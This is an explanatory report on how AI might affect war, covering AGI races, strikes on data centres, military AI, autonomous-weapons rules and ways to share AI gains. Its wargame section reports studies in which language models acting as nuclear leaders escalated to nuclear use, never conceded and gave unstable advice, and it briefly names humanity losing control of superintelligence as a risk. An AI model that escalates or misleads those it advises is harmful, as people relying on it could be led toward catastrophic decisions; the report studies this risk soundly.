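Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when no government knows how far its rivals have got or what they intend. She compares it with the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race could therefore be safer, if governments could follow one another's progress. AGI might then help them avoid mistakes, for instance by simulating a blockade and showing how the other side would probably react.

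Her argument addresses only the information problem. In the worked example, the two sides fight even though neither is uncertain about anything. Uncertainty can even preserve peace. If B thinks there is a 20% chance that A will become much stronger, B waits, but clear proof that A is about to become much stronger would make B attack. Transparency would help most if it showed that neither side was close to dominance.

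Kreps also assumes that governments can observe things like test results and the scale of training, which is partly true. Epoch AI estimated a Chinese data centre's compute from satellite images, but such images can't show new algorithms. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment of its research also show how little outsiders may learn about the most important question, how quickly AI is speeding up its own development.

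Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, thinks the speed of change is itself the danger. During the Cold War, the superpowers took many years to develop mutual deterrence, crisis hotlines and habits of military consultation. He warns that AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel forced to strike first on incomplete information. The worked example supports part of this argument, because B fights when its chance of winning falls suddenly but keeps the peace when the same fall is spread over all six periods.

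Events since these essays appeared in September 2025 have fitted Brundage's view of AI progress better than Kreps's. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expected AI to be superhuman at almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025, which was too early, but AI has since helped to solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics. He also predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Even if that happens, armies and factories will take longer to change, which is one reason Fearon expects new ideas to reach the battlefield slowly.

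According to Mueller, leaders' beliefs about the pace of progress matter more than the pace itself. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to become invulnerable has the same motive to attack as one that is right. But he adds that leaders with this motive must also decide that force would improve their situation, and that deterrence can still dissuade them.

Rendall and colleagues accept that Fearon may be right about first strikes but reply that even an unjustified fear of one could make states quick to fire in a crisis. They say a race to superintelligence carries three dangers: the rival might win, the race might cause a war, and humanity might lose control of the superintelligence. They do not estimate the probability of war, so their argument is compatible with the low figure that Burdette and Demelash suggest. But it does weaken the case for racing, because a rival that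 also believes winning is essential has a reason to stop the winner by force. For example, President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a Chinese official who took this literally would have to consider what China should do if it were losing.

Rendall and colleagues think that China is not yet bent on reaching superintelligence first. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, finds that AGI is rising on the Chinese government's list of priorities, but that the pursuit of AGI does not guide China's AI industry as it does Silicon Valley. The report also argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might fail. A preventive war between the United States and China seems very unlikely as long as leaders in both countries doubt that AGI would give its owner lasting dominance. The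 probability could rise quickly if they stopped doubting it.

### Data centres as targets

On 1 March 2026 Iran launched a drone attack that damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The United States and Israel had already begun bombing Iran. Drones directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a site in Bahrain by landing close to it, according to the company's status page, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026).

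At first it was unclear whether Iran had aimed at the data centres. Its Revolutionary Guard later said it had targeted the one in Bahrain because AWS ran computing for the US military there. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that AWS declined to comment on that claim. An American defence contractor said classified work of this kind stays in the US, though the strikes may have affected less sensitive data.

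AWS divides each region into separate zones so that the others can keep working if one fails. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, which the system was not designed to survive. Banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing company reported disruption. NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* also blames technical failures for closing the UAE stock market for two days and stranding tens of thousands of people at airports, though a war can close markets and airports without any damage to computers.

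The damage lasted much longer than the first reports suggested. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the Amazon data centres in both countries were still offline in September. Some customers had permanently lost their data, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

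These attacks are good evidence that a state can put a data centre out of action for months with fairly cheap weapons, and that at least one government regards commercial data centres as legitimate targets. They do little to show that a race for AI leads to war, because Iran was already at war and gave the American military's use of the site as its reason. The sites also provided ordinary cloud services, and neither Bahrain nor the UAE has nuclear weapons. Mueller had warned that AI facilities could come under attack in wars with other causes, such as one between China and the United States over Taiwan.

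A CNAS proposal published in August comes closer to a preventive attack. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, wants officials to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China makes a surprise breakthrough, including strikes before it has AGI. He says they would have to weigh the risk of a general war. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor with an AI-written summary, describes the report as suggesting strikes to stop China from reaching AGI first. The published recommendations are more cautious. They ask the US government to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene, to prepare to steal the technology if China succeeds first, and to open diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

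Stokes recommends only that the government study an attack, and CNAS does not speak for the government. Governments also plan for many wars they never fight. Still, the proposal shows that people close to American policy can imagine attacking a rival to stop it from reaching AGI. Burdette and Demelash, however, think a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly it already has. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, called striking data centres because of their possible future use "the height of recklessness". Public discussion of such plans might also lead China to disperse its data centres, which would make an attack less tempting, or to prepare to retaliate, which could make a crisis more dangerous.

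### A hidden advantage in cryptography

A sudden shift in power might come from something invisible, such as a new way to break codes. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the US government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

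The US government now knows about these weaknesses, but a foreign government cannot easily find out how serious they are. This is an extreme case of Fearon's information problem. If the NSA could read a rival's messages, it would have every reason to deny it, because the rival would change its codes, so the rival could not tell whether a denial was true. During the Second World War, Britain read German messages encrypted with the Enigma machine and kept this secret until the 1970s.

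It is much less clear that such an advantage could be decisive. Reading a rival's messages might reveal where its submarines were, but the attacker would still have to sink all of them. States can also protect their most important orders without relying on the mathematics that AI might break. Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have. If the codes are as long as the message and never reused, no computer, however powerful, can break the encryption. This is impractical for a bank with millions of customers, but orders to nuclear forces are short enough for it to work.

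Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who opposes slowing this research, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, any American advantage would probably be brief, and so a weaker reason for war. But a government needs years to replace all its codes and those of its armed forces. Until a rival had done this, it could not be sure which of its plans the United States had already read, and a crisis during those years would be more dangerous than usual.

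## Does the use of AI by armed forces make war more likely, and what limits it?

Even if AI gives no country lasting dominance, it could cause a war by rushing commanders, misleading them or making an attack seem likely to bring few losses. Armed forces already use AI in combat.

Both sides in Ukraine fly drones whose software locks on to a target for the last few hundred metres, so the drone can hit it even after jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. A person usually still picks the target. The war also produces data for training better systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a July 2026 investigation by three news organisations, which reported that Russia had traded combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI technology. Ukrainian intelligence says a Russian drone now in use has benefited from the trade.

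In its 2026 air campaign against Iran, the US military used Maven, a system from Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. The American commander in the region said people made the final decisions.

Governments began these wars for other reasons, so the wars are better evidence of how AI changes fighting than of whether it starts wars. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

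### Six routes from AI to war

Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak examined six possible routes to war in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to a summary by their employer, RAND, AI could shift the balance of power and tempt the stronger state to attack, or frighten the weaker one into a preventive war. It could also make aggression easier, or cause so much economic upheaval that leaders start a conflict abroad to deflect anger at home. Military AI could act by accident or escape control, and AI advisers could give leaders false or very hawkish advice.

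Inequality could lead to war between states through economic upheaval. A common example is Argentina, whose military government invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 during a recession and large protests. But researchers looking for a general pattern have found mixed results, and a government in economic trouble has less money to spend on a war.

Burdette and his co-authors conclude that none of the six routes is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to contain crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight reduce the risk further. These reasons are most convincing for deliberate attacks. Deterrence influences people who are deciding whether to fight, so it cannot stop a machine from firing by mistake. Leaders can contain a crisis only if they have time and a rough idea of what is happening, and military AI could deprive them of both.

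### Speed and misplaced trust

The practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues saw speed as the greatest military risk from AI. When asked for their top three risks, 62% included AI accelerating operations beyond what human commanders can control.

Suppose a ship's officers need a minute to decide whether an approaching object is a missile, while software needs two seconds. If a rival's missiles can arrive within that minute, the navy has to let the software fire. The rival now knows that a drone flying too close could draw fire that no officer ordered, so it has a reason to automate its own ships. If it does, both navies will have given up some control over when they fire, though neither wanted to.

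Speed can also make war less likely. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. If analysts need ten minutes to work out whether a warning is real and AI cuts this to two, the president has eight more minutes to think. Whether speed reduces the risk of war depends on whether governments use the time AI saves to deliberate or to act sooner.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. For example, in 2003 American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft after the system mistook them for missiles, killing three people. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds checking each person in Gaza a system called Lavender had marked as a militant, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli army disputed this account.

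Training may reduce the problem. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were ordinary adults with nothing at stake, so the experiment cannot show how officers behave in combat, but it suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an officer more prone to error.

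### Cheaper wars and harder guesses

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation completed in 2023, uses game theory to model a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving an attacker's chance of success, reducing the economic cost of fighting, or increasing the political benefits, though none of these effects is certain. Better weapons could also help prevent a war if they made a defender's promise to intervene more believable, so the dissertation advises the United States to concentrate on winning and mobilising cheaply.

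Critics of drones have long argued that leaders will fight more readily when they can risk machines instead of soldiers. Kant had the same worry about rulers whose citizens do not have to fight. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke point out in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) that for years the argument rested mostly on anecdotes, speculation and a few polls.

Survey experiments offer a better test, because researchers can give people different versions of the same imagined operation. In one American experiment with a non-random sample, described in The American Prospect, support fell if soldiers would die in the operation and rose noticeably if drones were used instead of soldiers. Possible civilian deaths reduced support even more than military deaths did. In the RAND dissertation's experiment on Russians, robots had no significant effect on support for an intervention,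 and moral arguments had the most influence.

These results are only a rough guide to real decisions. People may assume that a government sends drones because a mission is especially dangerous, which would distort the comparison. Public opinion also constrains some governments much more than others. Robots at the front do not protect the cities behind it, so they would reduce casualties far more in a raid on a weak country than in a war between great powers.

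The loss of a machine may also be easier to forgive than the loss of a pilot. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million. President Trump approved strikes in response and then called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

Governments are also more likely to fight when they misjudge who would win, and AI is harder to assess than tanks or missiles. A government may not learn how well an enemy's drone software works until they fight, and an update can quickly change its performance. Some practitioners in the survey also feared that leaders would trust AI's predictions of how an adversary would respond too much.

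### Hidden missiles and accidental clashes

AI could help an enemy find hidden nuclear missiles by combining data from images, radar and underwater sensors. Fearon doubts that this would make a first strike safe for the attacker, but a government might still fear one. It could respond by keeping its missiles on higher alert, or by letting a machine launch them if its leaders were dead.

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system of this kind, called Perimeter, in the 1980s. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report fears that a weaker nuclear state might build an AI version that malfunctions. Such a state would have a motive to build this kind of system, because a threat can be more believable when people have less control over carrying it out. Payne (2026) notes this effect in *AI Arms and Influence*, in a review of earlier experiments.

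AI can also help militaries hide their weapons. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette 2026) advises the US military to use AI for deception. If decoys improve as fast as sensors, hidden missiles may remain about as safe as they are now.

Autonomous systems could also clash by accident. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacting to one another helped wipe almost $1 trillion off the value of American shares within minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss almost as fast, partly because an exchange automatically paused trading in one important market for five seconds. Nobody has the authority to pause two rival fleets of autonomous ships. While the ships were still firing, people on each side would have to work out what had happened and persuade the other side that it was an accident.

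### Language models as national leaders

Payne, of King's College London, had three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of invented nuclear superpowers in 21 two-player games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

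In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which could destroy a country. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side made a nuclear show of force or went further, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne accepts that the games with deadlines also had different stories, which may explain part of the change. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two of them because of simulated accidents that replaced a model's choice with a more violent action. The opponent could not tell that these were accidents.

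Earlier simulations also found that models tend to escalate. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let models run invented countries and saw sudden escalation, arms races and, in rare cases, nuclear attacks. That same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

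*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, produced less alarming results. It put questions about nuclear policy to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. The questions were based on 151 scenarios, in half of which the model had to advise a nuclear-armed state how far to escalate in a crisis. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers to these crisis scenarios, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

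The two results are closer than they look, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each time. If every one of those 31 or so decisions carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of it happening at least once in a game would be

1 − 0.98<sup>31</sup> ≈ 47%

The rest of the difference may come from the setting. Payne's models faced opponents that escalated, and the games had winners and losers. In one scenario, a model was told that its opportunity might not come again.

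Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and his scenarios are deliberately artificial. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, so we cannot tell from their figures whether a president's advisers would be more cautious. The models tested are also older than the best ones of late 2026. The experiments are better evidence about the risks of using a model as an adviser, and the most worrying result here is that the answers were unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that the model might answer the same question differently the next time.

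The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This may partly reflect real differences in policy, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. But American planners who relied on a model to predict North Korea's behaviour might wrongly expect a nuclear threat.

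### Could AI prevent mistakes?

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as the launch of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. A good AI system might have recognised the reflections, but it might also have made the same mistake as the satellites, because nobody can train such a system on real nuclear attacks.

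Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days. The chance that an alarm is real then depends on how likely an attack was to begin with:

| | Ordinary day (1 in 1,000,000) | Severe crisis (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One false alarm in 10,000 days | 1% | 91% |
| One false alarm in 100,000 days | 9% | 99% |

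If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, leaders would have fewer chances to make a terrible mistake. But the remaining false alarms would be more convincing, especially in a crisis, and an officer who had rarely seen the system fail would be less ready to doubt it.

In the survey of practitioners by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 73% named intelligence analysis and early warning among the functions that could benefit most from AI. The 42 respondents who answered the nuclear questions were more doubtful. Half thought the risks of bringing AI into the command and control of nuclear weapons outweighed the benefits, while 21% took a positive view. Their leading concerns were wrong or ambiguous recommendations and automation bias under time pressure, each of which 62% placed in their top three. They worried more about accidental war than about a deliberate attack, and thought AI would be most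 useful for checking that states keep to nuclear agreements. With only 42 respondents, differences of a few points mean little, but the group clearly preferred using AI for monitoring to using it for command.

AI can also corrupt the evidence that warnings of attack depend on. In July 2026 Google briefly offered a tool that let anyone create fake satellite images. Within a day, people were circulating fake pictures of fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. Intelligence agencies with their own satellites would not easily be fooled, but a government without satellites might be, and so might a public demanding revenge.

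Military AI probably adds more to the danger of a crisis than to the number of crises. Most of the surveyed practitioners (54%) expected it to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% expected it to reduce that risk. When asked how AI would change conflict in general, the largest group (32%) did not know. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* expresses confidence that AI will not start a nuclear war soon. That seems right as long as people make the final decision, but AI could still give those people bad information.

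### Rules for autonomous weapons

There is broad support for limits among the practitioners. Almost all of them (96%) said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. A majority of 70% would forbid AI to start military actions that could lead to escalation between states, and 56% would forbid lethal weapons that act without human authorisation. States have agreed to much less:

| Limit | Who is bound | To what | Who checks |
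|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | All parties to a conflict | Spare civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions | Courts, rarely and after the event |
| Geneva decision of November 2026 | 128 states | Work on rules for autonomous weapons until 2028 | Nothing to check yet |
| General Assembly resolutions | Nobody | A call for negotiations | Nobody |
| Declaration at the 2026 summit on military AI | 35 states, by political promise | Principles such as human responsibility for weapons | Each state itself |
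| US–China statement of 2024 | Two states, by political promise | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nobody |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | The US military | Human judgement, testing and senior review | The Pentagon |
| AI companies' terms | Customers, by contract | No use for the purposes listed | The company, if it can see the use |

Diplomats use the term "autonomous weapon" for a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once somebody has activated it. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A news article points out that many military drones do not fit this description and that some weapons that do fit it contain no AI.

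States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

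The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity. The decision is a step forward because the experts had previously discussed only the elements of a possible instrument. But it does not restrict any weapons, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) points out, and armies will have updated their drones many times by 2028.

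Few states vote against UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons, but the opponents' isolation matters little because the votes are not binding. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against such a resolution. The United States joined the opponents in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee supported a call for negotiations.

The supporters could write a treaty of their own, as other groups of states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would not need American or Russian consent, but it would not bind either country. States can also leave these treaties when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia.

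Checking compliance would be difficult even if every country signed. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update might, within a day, let a drone that needed a pilot choose its own targets. A ban on weapons that target people might be somewhat easier to enforce because investigators could look for evidence after an attack, though they would still have to prove that no human chose the victim.

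The REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) don't need consensus because each government chooses whether to sign, but this also means the most important governments can stay out. The United States and China both endorsed the statement of the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the next one, in Seoul in 2024. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

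### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count similar statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. Governments give up almost nothing by making this promise, because no leader wants to hand that decision to a machine.

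The promise is also narrow, because it still allows AI to interpret the satellite data, estimate the enemy's intentions and draw up the list of options from which a human chooses. A president with six minutes to decide and one recommended option on the screen has only formal control. According to the foreword to the practitioner survey, AI is already entering the sensing, warning and decision-support parts of American nuclear command.

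National rules could fill this gap but have not clearly done so. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and senior officials can waive their own review in urgent cases. In Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists says the directive does not specifically cover nuclear weapons. He knows of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether and how AI should be used in nuclear command. Futurism reports that a senior official told Politico only that the administration supports human control.

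Mistaken beliefs about AI could make governments take greater risks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that a country's willingness to bring AI into its nuclear forces depends on its beliefs about AI progress as well as on the progress itself. A government that overestimated a rival's AI might adopt its own before it was ready. Of the 42 practitioners who answered the nuclear questions, 72% favoured confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information about how each side uses AI, while 26% would rely on informal norms.

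### When companies refuse

AI companies can limit military use by writing conditions into their contracts, but most have relaxed these limits. Google gave up its work on Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, but in February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024.

Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, the latter partly because it considered current models too unreliable. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Claude was still built into Maven when the attack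 on Iran began the next day.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order. OpenAI had meanwhile reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted lawful use of its AI in general but said the contract ruled out using it for domestic mass surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Critics replied that these protections relied largely on existing laws and Pentagon policies, which the government can change.

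The Pentagon's strongest argument is that a company should not decide how a country defends itself, because voters elect the government, not Anthropic. But any supplier may refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and the government can buy from another. One company's refusal forces a public argument and may delay a dangerous use, but it cannot prevent that use unless the other suppliers also refuse or legislators turn the restriction into law.

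Enforcement of companies' terms is also weak. A company may not be able to see what soldiers do with its model on a classified network. OpenAI said it would run its models on its own terms in the cloud and keep staff with security clearances involved. These measures should help, but outsiders cannot check whether they do. No company's terms can restrain an army that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

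## How could a government spread the gains among its citizens?

A government has far more power over how its citizens share the money from AI than over how foreign armies use the technology, because it can tax companies and pay people without a treaty. But it has to decide who pays, who owns the capital afterwards and who controls it. A later government could also take away some benefits much more easily than others.

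| Instrument | Who pays | Who owns the capital | Who decides | What a later government could withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Whoever pays the taxes behind them | Existing owners | The legislature | The payments, through an ordinary budget |
| Taxes on capital or automated labour | Owners, or their customers and workers if companies pass on the cost | Existing owners | The legislature | The tax and whatever it funds |
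| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers, or shareholders who must hand over shares | The state | The fund's managers and the politicians who appoint them | The payouts, and the capital if the law allows its sale |
| Personal shares of capital | Taxpayers, shareholders or donors | Each citizen | Each citizen, if the shares carry votes | Future grants, but not easily the shares people already hold |
| Personal shares of compute | Taxpayers or AI companies | Usually the data centre's owner | Citizens choose the use, but the operator controls the machines | Access |

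Governments can combine these. A tax on capital could pay for cash, for instance, or fill a public wealth fund.

### How much control do citizens get?

Trammell and Ho compare ways for a state to hand out money, leaving aside how it raises it. The main difference, in their view, is how much control citizens get over the capital that produces the income. A universal basic income, an equal cash payment to everyone with no conditions, gives citizens very little control, because they can influence companies only by electing politicians who tax and regulate them. With a public wealth fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives each person shares, perhaps with limits on selling them, and the dividends go directly to that person without passing through the government.

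As an extreme option, Trammell and Ho imagine "kill switches" that would let citizens shut down particular machines, much as workers can stop production by striking. They mean this mainly as an illustration. An enemy that gained control of the switches could stop a country's economy without an armed attack.

The argument for giving people control is that cash payments last only as long as those in power want to continue them. Citizens whose work nobody needs have little to bargain with. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, because existing support for people who do no paid work partly enforces itself. Taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes any individual taxpayer who cheats.

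If a government wants citizens to own capital, there are reasons to give it to them directly rather than give them cash to buy it. Many people would probably save too little of the cash, having grown up expecting to live on wages. Widespread ownership might also protect people who own nothing, by making it harder for a few rich owners to dominate politics. And a large fund can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers.

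Alaska shows that a government can cut the payments even when the capital is protected. The state put part of its oil income into a Permanent Fund, and its constitution has protected the fund's principal since 1976. In 1982 the state began paying every resident an annual dividend. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the veto, ruling that dividends must compete for funding like any other programme. The fund now holds over $89 billion, about $120,000 per resident, and the 2025 dividend was $1,000. Cutting the dividend took the same amount from rich and poor, whereas an income tax, which Alaska does not have, would have taken more from the rich.

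Norway uses its sovereign wealth fund to help pay for public services instead of sending cheques to citizens. The fund holds more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen. Since 2001, governments have followed a rule to spend only the fund's expected return over time, which they now estimate at 3% a year after inflation. Parliament could drop the rule, but the main parties have largely kept to it.

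Personal ownership carries a different risk, because people can sell their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving nearly 150 million citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people who needed money sold their vouchers cheaply or put them into investment funds that collapsed, and managers and financiers ended up with much of Russian industry. Inflation and weak courts made this worse than it would be in a stable country. Still, Russia's experience supports the view that universal basic capital produces a lasting reduction in inequality only if people cannot sell their shares or accumulate other people's.

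### What works at each stage of automation

The best instrument depends partly on how much work machines can do. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare most of the proposals in one model. Output *Y* comes from physical capital *K*, which includes chips and robots, and from thinking, which either people (*H*) or software (*AI*) can supply:

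*Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*))

Capital and thinking complement each other. A warehouse full of robots produces nothing without instructions, and instructions produce nothing without machines.

At first, people use AI only as a tool. As software becomes abundant, human thinking remains scarce, so software's share of income rises for a while and then shrinks towards zero. Later, software can do some essential tasks alone. People move to the remaining tasks, where they are scarce and well paid, and inequality rises for longer before falling back towards its old level. Finally, software can do every essential task, which is Growiec and colleagues' narrower definition of "transformative AI". Chips and robots then become the bottleneck, and capital's share of income approaches 100%.

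In the long run, the policies have these effects if the government divides any revenue equally among its citizens:

| Policy | While some essential tasks need people | After full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Personal shares of capital | Less unequal ownership and incomes | The same |
| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | Less unequal incomes | The same |
| Permits to build chips and robots, sold at auction | Less unequal incomes | The same |
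| Taxes on land and energy | A weaker effect on incomes | The same |
| Tax on consumption | A weaker effect on incomes | The same, but it could fail if people consume little of the output |
| Tax on the use of AI software | No lasting effect | No lasting effect |

Cash payments have no row of their own because their effect depends on who pays for them.

A tax on AI software, often called a token tax because it would apply to each small piece of text a model processes, may work well at first. Growiec and colleagues think it could initially reduce inequality more than a general capital tax because ownership of AI companies is so concentrated. But the tax could raise much less later if software became cheap, which would require some competition. For example, if software earned 20% of national income during the transition and 1% later, a 50% tax on it would raise 10% of national income at first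 and 0.5% later. If one company had the only superintelligent model and charged as much as customers would pay, the tax might keep raising substantial revenue.

Taxes on land and energy are harder to avoid, since nobody can move land abroad and meters already measure electricity. But less than 5% of income comes from natural resources, so even a tax that took that entire share would raise less than 5% of income.

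Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), favour consumption taxes during the transition because they discourage saving less than taxes on investment returns do. If someone saves $100 for 20 years at 5%, it grows to $265, but a 50% tax on each year's return would leave only $164. A constant consumption tax takes the same percentage whether people spend their money now or later. The poor spend a larger share of their income than the rich, so a fair consumption tax needs payments or lower rates for poor people. If companies reinvested nearly everything in data centres, there would be little consumption to tax.

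Governments could charge companies for permits before they build. *AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen et al., 2026) describes a scenario in which countries cap the production of chips and robots, auction permits and give the revenue to citizens. Governments could monitor construction sites more easily than they could trace profits through tax havens. The plan depends on countries agreeing to a cap, so it would also limit the race between them.

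A government can produce the same incomes by taxing capital income and distributing the revenue or by giving people shares of the capital. Suppose ten people each earn 10 in wages, and one of them also owns all the capital, which earns 900. A 50% tax on capital income, divided equally, gives everyone 45. The owner ends up with 505 and the others with 55 each. Dividing half the capital equally among the ten leads to the same incomes. But if a new government cut the tax to 10%, the others' incomes would fall to 19 each. To reduce their incomes that much if they owned shares, it would have to confiscate the shares or tax the dividends heavily.

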